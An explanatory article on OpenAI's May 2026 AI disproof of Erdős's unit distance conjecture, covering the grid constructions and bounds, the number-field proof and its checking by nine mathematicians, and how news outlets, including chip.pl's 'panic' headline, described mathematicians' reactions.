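# Mathematicians' reaction to OpenAI's solution of an 80-year-old problem, May to July 2026

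## What was the 80-year-old problem, and when was it solved?

The unit distance problem is the question of how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős raised it in 1946, in *On Sets of Distances of n Points*, and came to believe that the number grows only barely faster than n, which is now called the unit distance conjecture. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI models had disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians had examined the argument, and they published their own shorter version with the announcement in a companion paper, Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. Many mathematicians admired the result, and many also worried about what it meant for their careers, their students and how their field checks and credits proofs. On 18 July, the Polish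 technology site chip.pl reported that researchers were panicking.

Erdős, who died in 1996, co-wrote more than 1,500 papers and left behind hundreds of open questions, often with a cash reward, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website of these Erdős problems, where the unit distance problem is number 90.

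### The grid, and a better choice of unit

Three points can form an equilateral triangle, which gives three pairs. Two such triangles glued along a side give four points and five pairs. With nine points, the answer is less obvious. Keith Devlin, in *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem*, compares a straight line, which gives 8 pairs, with a 3×3 grid, which gives 12. The true maximum is 18, according to MathWorld's *Erdős Unit Distance Problem*, which lists exact values only up to 21 points. Nobody expects a neat formula that works for every number of points, n. Mathematicians want to know how fast the maximum, written u(n), grows as n becomes very large.

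Placing n points 1 apart on a line gives n − 1 pairs at distance 1. A large square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n, because each inner point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair contains two points. Erdős found that the same grid can give many more pairs if one counts a different distance.

By Pythagoras, a point that lies a steps across and b steps up is at distance √(a² + b²). Since 5 = 1² + 2², an inner point has eight neighbours at distance √5, each one step away in one direction and two in the other, with every choice of sign and order. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each gives eight neighbours, so an inner point has 16 at distance √65. Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of √65, about 8.06, turns that distance into exactly 1, so each inner point has 16 neighbours at unit distance instead of four. Adjacent grid points are then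 only about 0.12 apart. This is allowed because, as Emmerich (2026) points out in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, the unit distance problem is not a packing problem, and points may be as close together as one likes.

Points near the border have fewer partners, so the gain depends on the grid's size. In a grid with m points on each side, a move of a across and b up fits in (m − a)(m − b) places. Emmerich uses this rule to count 1,848 pairs at distance √5 in a 23×23 grid. The same rule gives the other entries below.

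| Distance that becomes the unit | Neighbours of an inner point | Pairs in a 23×23 grid (529 points) | Pairs in a 1,000×1,000 grid (a million points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1,012 | 1,998,000 |
| √5 | 8 | 1,848 | 3,988,008 |
| √65 | 16 | 2,536 | 7,920,144 |
| √1105 | 32 | 0 | 15,333,376 |

The zero appears because √1105 is about 33.2, and no two points of the small grid are that far apart. A larger grid contains longer distances, and a well-chosen one occurs more often.

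The numbers 5, 65 (5 × 13) and 1105 (5 × 13 × 17) are products of primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, and each new prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours. In the companion paper, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers describes the method as looking for a number no larger than n that is a sum of two squares in as many ways as possible. The limit of n comes from the grid, whose side is √n steps long.

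Roughly log n / log log n suitable primes fit into a product of size n, where log is the natural logarithm and log log n is the logarithm of log n. Each prime doubles the number of neighbours, so a point has about 2^(log n / log log n) of them. This equals n^(c/log log n), where c is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Multiplying by the n points gives a total of about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs.

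An exponent of exactly 1 would mean that the number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of points. The extra term, c/log log n, raises the exponent slightly above 1, but it shrinks extremely slowly as n grows. Log log n is about 2.6 when n is a million and only 5.4 when n is 1 followed by a hundred zeros. The number of pairs in Erdős's grid therefore eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n, even though the exponent falls back towards 1.

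### The bounds, and what Erdős believed

A construction like the grid gives a lower bound, meaning that u(n) is at least this large. An upper bound is a proof that no arrangement can exceed some amount, and Erdős gave one in 1946 too. If two points are called partners when they are at unit distance, then a common partner of any two points must lie on the unit circle around each. Two such circles cross at most twice, so any two points have at most two common partners. If each point has d partners on average, there are at least about nd²/2 ways to pick a point together with two of its partners. But there are only about n²/2 pairs of points, and each pair can be picked as the two partners of at most two points. So nd²/2 is at most about n², d is at most about √(2n), and the total number of unit distances is at most a fixed multiple of n^(3/2).

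In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the upper bound to order n^(4/3). Later work has improved only the constant factor, not the exponent. Ágoston and Pálvölgyi reduced that factor from 8 to 2.09 in 2020. For a million points, the maximum is therefore between the 15 million pairs of the rescaled grid and about 209 million.

Erdős thought that the true growth rate lay at the bottom of this range. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of his conjecture. The stronger form says that the grid's rate, n^(1 + c/log log n), is the best possible. The weaker form allows n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that tends to 0 as n grows. This means that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.001, the number of unit distances is less than n to that power once n is large enough.

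Most specialists agreed with Erdős. Nobody had improved on the grid in decades, and mathematicians had proved that the conjecture holds for "most" other ways of measuring distance in the plane, as OpenAI notes in its announcement. Erdős's 1946 paper also asked a related question, the distinct distances problem: how few different distances can n points have? The unit distance conjecture would imply a nearly complete answer, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved in work published in 2015. Gowers took this as a sign that the unit distance conjecture would be proved too, and writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Pach, Raz and Solymosi, in *Erdős's Unit Distance Problem and Rigidity*, also call the grid's rate "conjectured to be optimal" and try to lower the upper bound.

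Mathematicians considered the problem important, though it looks like something from a puzzle book. Noga Alon of Princeton, who heard Erdős mention it in many lectures, writes in the companion paper that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had probably thought about it, and that it has close ties to number theory and algebraic geometry. Erdős offered $300 for an answer in 1982 and had raised it to $500 by 1995. Bloom, who traced the offers, found that either a proof or a disproof would earn the money. On 16 April 2026 Bloom put the problem on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, partly to answer people who had concluded from AI's earlier successes that all of Erdős's questions were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten at some point. OpenAI announced its solution about five weeks later.

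### What OpenAI's model showed

The model found a counterexample, a case that shows a general claim to be false. Because the conjecture is about growth, the counterexample had to be an endless family of point arrangements rather than a single one. The family contains arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances, where ε is a fixed number above 0. In Erdős's grid, the extra piece of the exponent shrinks toward 0 as n grows, but here it never falls below ε. Both forms of the conjecture are therefore false. The construction replaces the grid with points taken from number fields, which are number systems made by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions.

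The model's proof gave no value for ε. The version in the companion paper yields about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture. Will Sawin of Princeton, one of the companion paper's nine authors, sharpened every step and reached 0.014. Others then tuned Sawin's method, some with ChatGPT's help, and by June the reported values had passed 0.036, according to Emmerich. OpenAI's theorem covers infinitely many values of n, but in July Lee, Pohoata and Zhu gave a construction for every n, according to MathWorld.

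The conjecture and the discovery both concern what happens as n grows without limit, and the discovery doesn't help anyone who wants to draw a good arrangement of points. For a million points, n^1.014 is about 1.2 million, which is worse than the plain unscaled grid. With c at 0.69, a rough calculation suggests that n^1.014 overtakes Erdős's rate only when n has around 10²¹ digits.

The conjecture has been solved, but the unit distance problem itself is still open. Erdős asked for a proof or a disproof of the conjecture, and there is now a disproof. The day after the announcement, Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the conjecture had "at last been solved", and Bloom counts it as a solved $500 problem. The unit distance problem remains open because nobody knows how fast u(n) grows, and the mathematics blog 11011110, in *Non-coplanar unit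 distances*, called reports of the problem's death at the hands of AI greatly exaggerated. The lower exponent has risen from 1 to about 1.036, while the upper one is still 4/3, or about 1.333. Better tuning cannot close this gap, since Sawin also showed that the method can never take the exponent past about 1.243, a limit that the reference page *Erdős unit distance exponent* lists beside the bounds. Work on the upper bound has picked up again. A week after the announcement, Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, tried to show that n^(4/3) is too high, but did not succeed.

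It is best to say that OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and to use "solved the problem" only in that sense. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) gets this about right, calling the proof the first historically significant one from an AI model but not a definitive result.

### May, not July

OpenAI announced the result on 20 May 2026, and the companion paper and Sawin's improvement carry the same date. News of the result kept resurfacing, however. The chip.pl article by Aleksander Kowal (2026), *Sztuczna inteligencja rozwiązała problem matematyczny*, appeared on 18 July. Its full headline translates roughly as "Artificial intelligence solved a mathematical problem that scientists had struggled with for 80 years. Now they are panicking badly". Kowal's text correctly places the breakthrough in May, but a reader who saw only the headline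 could easily mistake the two-month-old result for a new one.

Garland (2026) covered the result even later than Kowal, on 3 November, in *An AI Breakthrough Just Solved An 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, with the word "just" still in the headline. The result can also be confused with OpenAI's separate proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a question more than 50 years old about networks of points and lines. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* covers that proof, which came from a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

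Mathematicians had had eight weeks to consider the result by the time of Kowal's article, and some had already organised. On 2 June, a group of 16 researchers published the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. In it, they ask mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for the accuracy of their work. Checking was a concern even for a proof as short as this one. The nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper had verified their version by reading it, whereas other AI proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The International Congress of Mathematicians (ICM), which meets every four years, opened in Philadelphia on 23 July, five days after the chip.pl report.

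## Did researchers panic, as chip.pl reported?

The chip.pl article does not support its headline. Kowal doesn't describe anyone panicking, and the two mathematicians he names both sound calm. Mathematicians quoted in other reports from May to mid-July found the result surprising, disagreed about what it meant or worried about what would follow. The closest thing to panic before 18 July was one evening of alarm that Timothy Gowers described, which had passed by the next morning. Some mathematicians used much stronger language in late July and August, mostly after newer AI results.

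### What Kowal wrote

The claim of panic comes from the headline, where "Teraz ostro panikują" ("Now they are panicking hard") refers to the "naukowcy" (scientists) in the previous sentence. No word for panic appears in the article itself. Kowal opens more mildly, writing that many mathematicians wonder how the future of their discipline will change and whether that future is desirable. He may not have chosen the headline's verb, since editors often write headlines.

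Most of his facts are right. He gives the correct conjecture, year and month, and reports that mathematicians reviewed and accepted the argument. He goes too far in writing that one of the most famous open problems has passed into history, because nobody yet knows how fast the number of unit distances grows. The "particular stir" he describes sounds more like astonishment than fear. He attributes it to the AI going beyond complicated calculation and joining distant branches of mathematics in a way that many specialists had not considered.

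Fear enters in a single paragraph, where Kowal writes that not everyone greeted the news with enthusiasm. He lists four worries:

- Humans may lose the leading role in discovering theorems.
- If a machine produces a proof and people only verify it, it is unclear who the author is.
- AI may affect how future mathematicians learn their subject.
- Researchers may end up designing AI systems more than solving problems themselves.

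Kowal uses the word "fear" only for the first of these, and he doesn't name any mathematicians who feel it. He presents authorship as an open question and the other two as subjects of discussion, and adds that he can understand this way of thinking. All four were under discussion by July. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who co-wrote the companion paper, had already told Scientific American in May that the AI hadn't credited similar earlier ideas. But someone can worry about authorship or teaching without panicking, and Kowal reports nothing further that would amount to panic.

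The two people Kowal names are not frightened. In his paraphrase, Noga Alon thinks that AI is already changing how mathematicians do research, and that the unit distance result is the most spectacular example but not the only one. Kowal then turns to "more balanced" opinions, citing Thomas Chen of the University of Texas at Austin. Chen expects AI to become an extremely valuable tool, though mathematicians still have to define its place. He thinks it should help them look for new ideas, much as computers took over complicated calculations, but should not replace mathematicians.

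### Where the two remarks came from

Kowal quotes neither man directly and gives no date or occasion for either remark. The only source he links to is OpenAI's proof, which doesn't include the outside mathematicians' opinions. They gave those in the separate companion paper.

Alon's remark probably comes from two texts, which together contain nearly everything in Kowal's paraphrase. In his part of the companion paper, Alon gives his impression that AI tools "are capable of changing research in mathematics in a dramatic way", calls the solution "spectacular" and says it is hard to overestimate the possible impact. The idea that the solution was one example among several appears in the abstract of *Erdős Problems and speculations about the power of AI models* (Alon, 2026), a lecture scheduled for 9 June at the Technion in Israel. There Alon mentions several Erdős problems that AI systems had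 recently solved alone or helped to solve, and promises "particular emphasis" on the unit distance problem.

In May Alon wrote that AI was capable of changing research, while in Kowal's version the change is already happening. The closest match is Alon's remark in Quanta Magazine that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". Quanta published it on 3 August, 16 days after the chip.pl article, so Kowal cannot have taken it from there. Alon may have said something similar to another journalist earlier, or Kowal may have worded the May text a little more strongly.

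Chen's remark is harder to trace. Kowal does not say where Chen made it, and no earlier report of it has surfaced. Chen was not one of the companion paper's nine authors. According to his UT Austin profile, *Thomas Chen*, he chaired the mathematics department from 2017 to 2024 and works on the mathematical foundations of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. He is therefore a plausible person to ask about AI, and the opinion is common, but readers have no way to check the remark.

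### How other outlets described the mood

By the time of the chip.pl article, other outlets had been covering the result for two months. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University in Australia, explained it for The Conversation in *An AI solution to an 80‑year‑old problem has shocked mathematicians* (Lee, 2026). QOSHE (2026), a site that collects columns, listed the article under that title on 26 May, and AIhub republished it on 2 June. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) discussed the result alongside an earlier Erdős problem that an amateur, Liam Price, had solved by giving it to GPT-5.4 Pro.

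In June, Science News published Hulick (2026), *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, and the Washington Post published Johnson (2026), *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, whose headline continues "Does AI mean it's over?" Fortune published Roytburg (2026), *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, three days after Kowal's report. It is mainly about a newer result, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and discusses the unit distance conjecture as background.

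| Report | Date (2026) | Emotion in the headline | Who speaks, and what they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific American | 21 May | None | Gowers: no earlier AI proof came close. Litt: the AI "got lucky" with a case that experts had missed. Wood: mathematicians urgently need to decide how to handle AI's failure to give credit. |
| Lee, The Conversation | 26 May | Shock | Litt: the result is interesting in itself. Gowers: it deserves a place in a top journal. |
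| Physics World | 29 May | Debate | Shankar: AI can have original ideas. Bessis: proofs written for computers may teach people little. Bloom: AI does better at some kinds of mathematics than others. |
| Hulick, Science News | 8 June | Concern | Hulick's own summary: the result is correct but challenges norms on checking, credit and openness. |
| Johnson, Washington Post | 14 June | Fear that human mathematics may be over | Hairer: everybody is impressed, but checking AI's work takes a lot of effort. Ochigame: the job may change but will not vanish. |
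| Kowal, chip.pl | 18 July | Panic | Alon: AI is changing research. Chen: AI should help mathematicians, not replace them. |
| Roytburg, Fortune | 21 July | Unease | Mathew: the change is unsettling, "especially for junior mathematicians". Buzzard: it is "a great time to be alive". |

The emotion in a headline often depended more on the outlet than on the text. The site Mapping Ignorance republished Lee's article as *An AI solution to an 80‑year‑old Erdős problem*, a title that doesn't mention shock, but the first sentence still described OpenAI as having "shocked the mathematical community". The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* draws on the Fortune report, which presented some of the same material as "unsettling". Smithsonian Magazine's headline on the unit distance result was calm, describing mathematicians only as "puzzled". In *OpenAI Just Solved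 an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the newsletter Breaking Math asked readers, "Should Mathematicians Be Worried?"

Search traffic explains at least one of the late reports. The tags on Garland's November article for the technology site BGR list "SEO Keyword Tools" as the source of the idea. These tools show what people type into search engines. The chip.pl page has no comparable tag, so Kowal's reason for returning to the May result in July is unknown.

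### Shock, debate, worry or panic?

Panic is a sudden fear strong enough to overwhelm judgement. Shock is a reaction to something unexpected, and a person can be shocked and delighted at once. A debate requires people who disagree. Worry is about what may happen later, and worried people can still think about it.

The people Lee quotes do not sound shocked. Litt and Gowers both praise the result, and the shock comes from the headline and Lee's own opening. The companion paper provides better evidence. In it, Thomas Bloom writes that he was "very surprised" that AI had solved a problem from his top-ten list so soon. His surprise weakened when he learnt that the model had found a counterexample and not a proof of the conjecture, and again when he saw that the construction was, in hindsight, a natural extension of Erdős's grid. Alon was surprised that the conjecture was false. The mathematicians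 who examined the result were therefore surprised, and "shock" slightly overstates their reaction.

Physics World did report a debate. Arul Shankar, another author of the companion paper, credits the model with "original ingenious ideas". David Bessis, a former mathematician who now writes about science, thinks people who celebrate such successes mistake mathematics for a process of churning out theorems. He is also wary of proofs written in Lean, because people can't always read them and may learn little from them. François Charton, who works for the AI start-up AxiomMath, sees AI as another tool in a line that began with the abacus, and expects mathematicians to move on to new questions.

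They disagreed more about AI in mathematics generally than about the unit distance conjecture. The nine mathematicians had checked that proof by reading it, so Bessis's complaint about Lean does not apply to it. Shankar's praise came from OpenAI's announcement, and Charton's employer depends on mathematicians finding AI useful. Their opinions may still be right, but the article is weak evidence of how ordinary mathematicians reacted.

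The evidence for worry is the strongest. Wood complained about credit, and Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist in Lausanne and London, told Johnson that AI does not always get things right and "somehow doesn't write in an honest way". According to the subheading of Johnson's article, "some" worry about an "existential threat" to the discipline, but Hairer made the more practical objection that it takes a lot of effort to convince oneself that an AI's argument is correct. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist at Leiden University who helped write the Leiden Declaration, expected mathematicians to spend more of their time setting directions and judging which ideas matter.

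Johnson also describes mathematicians responding in an orderly way. In June about 30 of them met at Harvard to grade AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but never published. Seven of the ten received a correct solution from at least one of the four systems. The project, First Proof, was partly an attempt to take back control of the story from technology companies. By mid-June more than 2,300 people had signed the Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles. Both responses are consistent with worry, but they required patience and planning, which fits badly with panic.

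The most alarmed reaction that any named mathematician reported from May was based on a misunderstanding. In the companion paper, Gowers writes that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told him about the result on a Zoom call late one afternoon, and that he thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening considering that it might soon be "all over for mathematicians". The next morning he learned from an email that the model had disproved it, which came as "a big relief". He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things, whereas a proof seemed to require a major new idea. He remained uneasy about the real result, and still thought it would probably become very hard for humans to compete with AI at solving problems.

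The May quotations come from a narrow group, however. Gowers, Litt, Wood, Bloom, Alon and Shankar all wrote parts of the companion paper. OpenAI had contacted mathematicians privately to check the proof, and Scientific American describes Gowers's text as commentary that the company solicited. The six also had time to get used to the news before the public heard it, and Litt writes that he spent much of a weekend playing with variants of the argument. Most of them were established mathematicians with secure positions, and a doctoral student reading the announcement may have felt differently. Some researchers may have panicked in private between May and July and preferred not to tell a journalist. But neither Kowal nor the reporters before him cited anyone who said they had panicked.

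### The stronger language came later

The dates rule out the Jacobian counterexample as the subject of the panic headline, although it made news around the same time and caused a bigger stir online. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* dates that result to 19 July, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic presented a counterexample he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The chip.pl page lists its publication time as 18:56 on 18 July and its last change as three seconds later, so it is unlikely that an editor added the word "panic" after the news from Anthropic.

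Two days after the Jacobian news, Roytburg called mathematicians' reaction a familiar "mixture of dread and amazement". The phrase is the reporter's own, but it roughly matches the reactions of the two mathematicians interviewed. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, found the pace of change unsettling, while Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London was delighted. Mathew's comment is much closer to worry than to panic, and it concerns a result that did not exist when Kowal wrote.

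An essay by the mathematician Kirwin Hampshire, *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, comes nearer to Kowal's headline. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in his blog post *1st August 2026* (Willison, 2026) that the essay had appeared the week before and described "a profound spiritual crisis". The results that set off this crisis came before 1 August, when OpenAI announced ten further AI results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The unit distance disproof may have been among the earlier results. A spiritual crisis differs from panic because it can be slow and reflective, and Kowal could not have read the essay, which came out after his article.

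The ten results drew the strongest language. In an essay on 2 August, Tasmin Chu, a PhD student at the California Institute of Technology, wrote that she had spent the day "crashing out", slang for losing one's composure, and had learned that top mathematicians were doing the same. She called the essay "a polemic, not a press release", so it may exaggerate for effect, but it is a first-hand description of something like panic. Coda Story quoted her later in August in a long report based on interviews with more than a dozen leading mathematicians, which described human mathematicians "at all levels" as "reeling". Other reactions in the report varied. Miek Messerschmidt, a lecturer in Johannesburg, felt both relieved and disconcerted when Claude solved in half an hour a problem that had stumped him. Po-Shen Loh of Carnegie Mellon University thought that mathematicians were facing an "existential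 crisis" and were working through it as they would a mathematical problem.

Other August reports describe much the same range of reactions. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* appeared within days of the ten results. The Decoder reported "mixed feelings". *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, says that an off-the-record meeting of about 40 top mathematicians at OpenAI's offices that month was probably "mostly pretty glum", judging by what mathematicians had recently published. It argues that the gloom is premature, at least in the short term. By the end of the month, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had connected the mathematicians' situation with a wider fear that AI would replace office workers. Drew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute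 of Technology told its reporters that some AI companies had chosen mathematics as a stand-in for almost any work that needs intelligence.

Joseph Howlett's reporting for Scientific American shows the change most clearly. In May he covered the unit distance result under an unemotional headline about a breakthrough. In September the magazine published Howlett (2026), *The summer AI ate math*, on a web page titled "Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse". The Jacobian counterexample and OpenAI's ten results came between the two articles. A journalist writing about panic in the first week of August could have cited Chu. Kowal cited no one, and wrote two weeks too early to cite Chu.

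## How did the counterexample work, and who checked it?

The arrangement that refuted the unit distance conjecture is based on Erdős's grid. OpenAI's model built a grid in a space of very many dimensions, using a number system in which a huge number of steps have length exactly 1, and then flattened it onto the plane. A full proof requires graduate-level algebra, but the ideas behind it are simpler.

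### From the grid to a larger number system

The complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, represents the grid point a steps across and b steps up. When a and b are whole numbers, a + bi is called a Gaussian integer, and OpenAI starts from these numbers when it explains the proof in its announcement. They factorise much as ordinary whole numbers do, except that some ordinary primes factorise further, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). The factors in each pair are conjugates, meaning they differ only in the sign of i. Multiplying any number by its conjugate gives the square of the number's distance from 0.

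Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 always gives a number at distance √65 from 0, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. There are four such products, and quarter turns of each give the 16 neighbours at that distance.

Each further prime doubles the number of neighbours, but a new prime p also multiplies the squared distance by p, so the grid needs about p times as many points. The small primes soon run out, and every doubling then requires a larger increase in the number of points than the last. The Fields medallist Terence Tao does this calculation in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) and finds that, with primes of size about T, the exponent exceeds 1 by roughly log 2 / log T, which tends to 0 as the primes get larger.

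The model's construction gets more doublings from each prime. Suppose the numbers include √3 as well as i, so that they have the form a + bi + c√3 + di√3. Then 13 = (4 + √3)(4 − √3), and each factor splits again into a conjugate pair. The prime 13 therefore provides two pairs instead of one, and each doubling involves about the same trade-off as before.

*Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, OpenAI's write-up of the proof, does this on a large scale. It takes a number field L made only from polynomials whose roots are all real, and adds i. The degree of L, written f here, is the number of fractions needed to specify an element of L, so it is 2 for numbers of the form a + c√3. A prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 and splits into as many factors as possible in L provides f conjugate pairs.

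### Finding steps of length 1

In large fields, one number can have several different factorisations, so mathematicians instead factorise ideals, which are sets of numbers that stand in for the missing factors. Two ideals are in the same class if multiplying one by some element of the field gives the other. The number of classes, called the class number, is 1 for the Gaussian integers and can be very large for other fields.

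If t primes each provide f pairs of ideals, choosing one ideal from every pair and multiplying the choices gives 2^(tf) different products. By the pigeonhole principle, some class must contain at least the average number of these products, which is 2^(tf) divided by the class number.

Any two products in that class differ by an element α of the field. Dividing α by its conjugate gives a number with absolute value 1, which is a step of length 1 in the plane. For example, the Gaussian integer 2 + i gives (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5, which is the point (0.6, 0.8), at distance 1 from 0.

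Comparing every product in the class with one fixed product gives a different step each time. The steps contain fractions, but their denominators all divide one fixed number, the square of the product of the t primes. If the denominators kept growing, the grid would have to keep getting finer, and the extra points would cancel the gain.

### Fixed primes and growing fields

Erdős kept his number system and added primes, whereas the model kept the same t primes and let the degree f grow without limit. The number of choices, 2^(tf), then grows exponentially with f, but the class number might grow faster and cancel the gain. The size of the class number depends on the discriminant, which measures how thinly a field's integers are spread out. The construction therefore needed an infinite sequence of fields whose discriminants grow only exponentially with the degree. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor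 Shafarevich showed that such sequences exist, as towers in which each field contains the one before.

Their theorem is about the symmetries of a tower. These can be described by d generators, which combine to give all the other symmetries, and r relations, which are equations the generators satisfy. If r is at most d²/4, there are infinitely many symmetries and the tower never ends. Forcing a prime to break up completely at every level adds relations, and each prime adds three in the model's tower because it starts from a field of degree 3. The model forced about d²/100 primes to break up, which added about 3d²/100 relations and kept the total well below d²/4.

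The rest of the proof compares growth rates. If the bottom field comes from ℓ auxiliary primes, d is at least ℓ − 1, so t can grow like ℓ². The class number is at most H^f for some H whose logarithm grows only like ℓ log ℓ, so 2^t is bigger than H when ℓ is large enough. The model fixed such an ℓ and then let f grow, so the number of steps of length 1 grows exponentially with f.

The last part of the proof maps these numbers to the plane. Each element of the field has several versions, obtained by replacing √3 with −√3 throughout, and likewise for other roots. If f of these versions are used as complex coordinates, the field's numbers with the permitted denominator form a lattice, a regular grid in 2f dimensions. The steps found earlier have absolute value 1 in every version, so each moves a lattice point by exactly 1 in all f coordinates.

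The model then selected the lattice points in a window where each coordinate lies in a disc. If the discs are large, a step of length 1 rarely leaves the window. By an averaging argument, the lattice can be shifted so that the window contains at least the expected share of pairs. Finally, the model kept only the first coordinate of each point. Every step still has length 1, and no two points land on the same spot, because two field elements with the same first coordinate are equal.

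This leaves n points in the plane, where n is at most e^(Bf) for a constant B. On average, each point has at least e^(γf/2) partners at unit distance, for a constant γ > 0. The average number of partners is therefore at least n^(γ/(2B)), and the exponent does not shrink as n grows.

### Why specialists had not tried it

Mathematicians had thought of generalising Erdős's grid to other number fields. In his part of the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Will Sawin explains why the idea looked useless. The natural approach is to pick one new field and take more and more of its points, as Erdős did with the Gaussian integers. But in the long run every field of this kind has about the same supply of suitable prime ideals of each size, so the calculation gives Erdős's bound again whichever field one picks. Since fields of higher degree gave no better bound, there was no apparent reason to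 try a sequence of fields with growing degree.

Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine authors, had come close. He had briefly looked for a counterexample among changing fields whose degree stayed below a limit, and made no progress. He had also thought of letting the degree increase, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. One has to decide how large the primes and the window should be, and how far the primes should break up, while the field is changing.

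Tao describes a less intimidating route, which someone found with Anthropic's Mythos model after OpenAI's announcement. It uses only i and the square roots of ordinary primes, and both the degree and the number of primes grow. This gives n^(1 + c/log log log n) pairs, which beats Erdős's grid, although the exponent still tends to 1 as n grows. Tao can easily imagine that a person or an AI could have found this version first and then improved it with Golod–Shafarevich towers.

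The idea of raising the degree has already helped elsewhere. *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) lists improved constructions for other old problems, including the sum-product problem over the real numbers. The question in that problem is whether a set of numbers can have both few different sums and few different products.

### The companion paper's shorter proof

Three of the nine authors, Alon, Bloom and Gowers, are known mainly for combinatorics. The other six, Daniel Litt, Sawin, Shankar, Tsimerman, Wood and Victor Wang, are known mainly for number theory or algebraic geometry, the fields the proof draws on. The paper gives a complete proof in about four pages, followed by a signed commentary from each author. The nine disagree somewhat on what the result implies about AI.

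They shortened the argument in two main ways. The model had used many primes, once each, and had to balance their number against the class number. After reading the proof, Sawin suggested using a single prime many times. If a pair of ideals may be used k times in a product, one can choose how many of those times to use each ideal, which gives k + 1 options instead of two. The class number stays the same however large k is, so the balancing is no longer needed. They also followed Wang's suggestion to build the tower from fields whose degrees are powers of 2, instead of the powers of 3 the model had used.

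Their example is small enough to check by hand. The tower comes from the six primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and the prime that splits is 101. The tower's symmetry group has 5 generators and at most 6 relations, and 6 is less than 5²/4 = 6.25, so the tower is infinite.

The authors also generalised the argument, proving the pigeonhole step for a wider class of fields and for any powers of the ideals. They showed that infinitely many primes can split completely in a single tower, by adapting work of Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. They write that, in hindsight, the model's way of controlling a limited number of primes was "unnecessarily subtle".

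### How large the gain is

The companion paper's exponent is about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, so the gain over n is a factor of n^(6.24 × 10⁻³⁸). This factor reaches 2 when n is about 2^(1.6 × 10³⁷), a number with nearly 5 × 10³⁶ digits.

The exponent is this small partly because the authors wanted a simple proof. They took k to be the smallest value for which their argument works, about 7.6 × 10¹⁷, so the choices only just outweigh the losses. Doubling k in their formula would raise the exponent to about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰, which is far larger but still useless in practice.

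Sawin aimed for a good exponent and reached 1.014114. His main change was to allow primes that break up only partly. Primes that break up completely tend to be very large, so this change let him use 2, 3, 5 and other small primes, which require far fewer points per doubling. He also used high powers of them, up to the 50th power for 2, and a sharper bound on the number of classes. His field comes from 13 primes and his steps from 22. Together these reach the limit set by his version of the Golod–Shafarevich condition, since 13 + 22 + 1 = 36 = 12²/4.

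The same calculation as before gives 1/0.014114, or about 71, so the gain reaches 2 near n = 2⁷¹, about 2 × 10²¹. The reference page *Erdős unit distance exponent* records the later improvements. One contributor, mlewko, replaced Sawin's 13 and 22 primes with 74 and 1,082 primes that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had selected. Within days another contributor, Naslund, improved parts of the argument itself.

| Version (2026) | Amount by which the exponent exceeds 1 | n at which the gain reaches 2 |
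|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proof | Above 0, no value given | Unknown |
| Companion paper | 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ | 2^(1.6 × 10³⁷) |
| Sawin, 20 May | 0.014114 | About 2 × 10²¹ |
| mlewko, 21 May | 0.03184 | About 3 × 10⁹ |
| Naslund, about 25 May | 0.03583 | About 2.5 × 10⁸ |

The last column is based only on the exponent. Sawin's theorem also divides the guaranteed number of pairs by a constant, about 2 × 10¹⁷ for the primes he chose. With that constant included, the theorem doesn't guarantee twice as many pairs as points until n has about 1,270 digits.

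### From one answer to a checked proof

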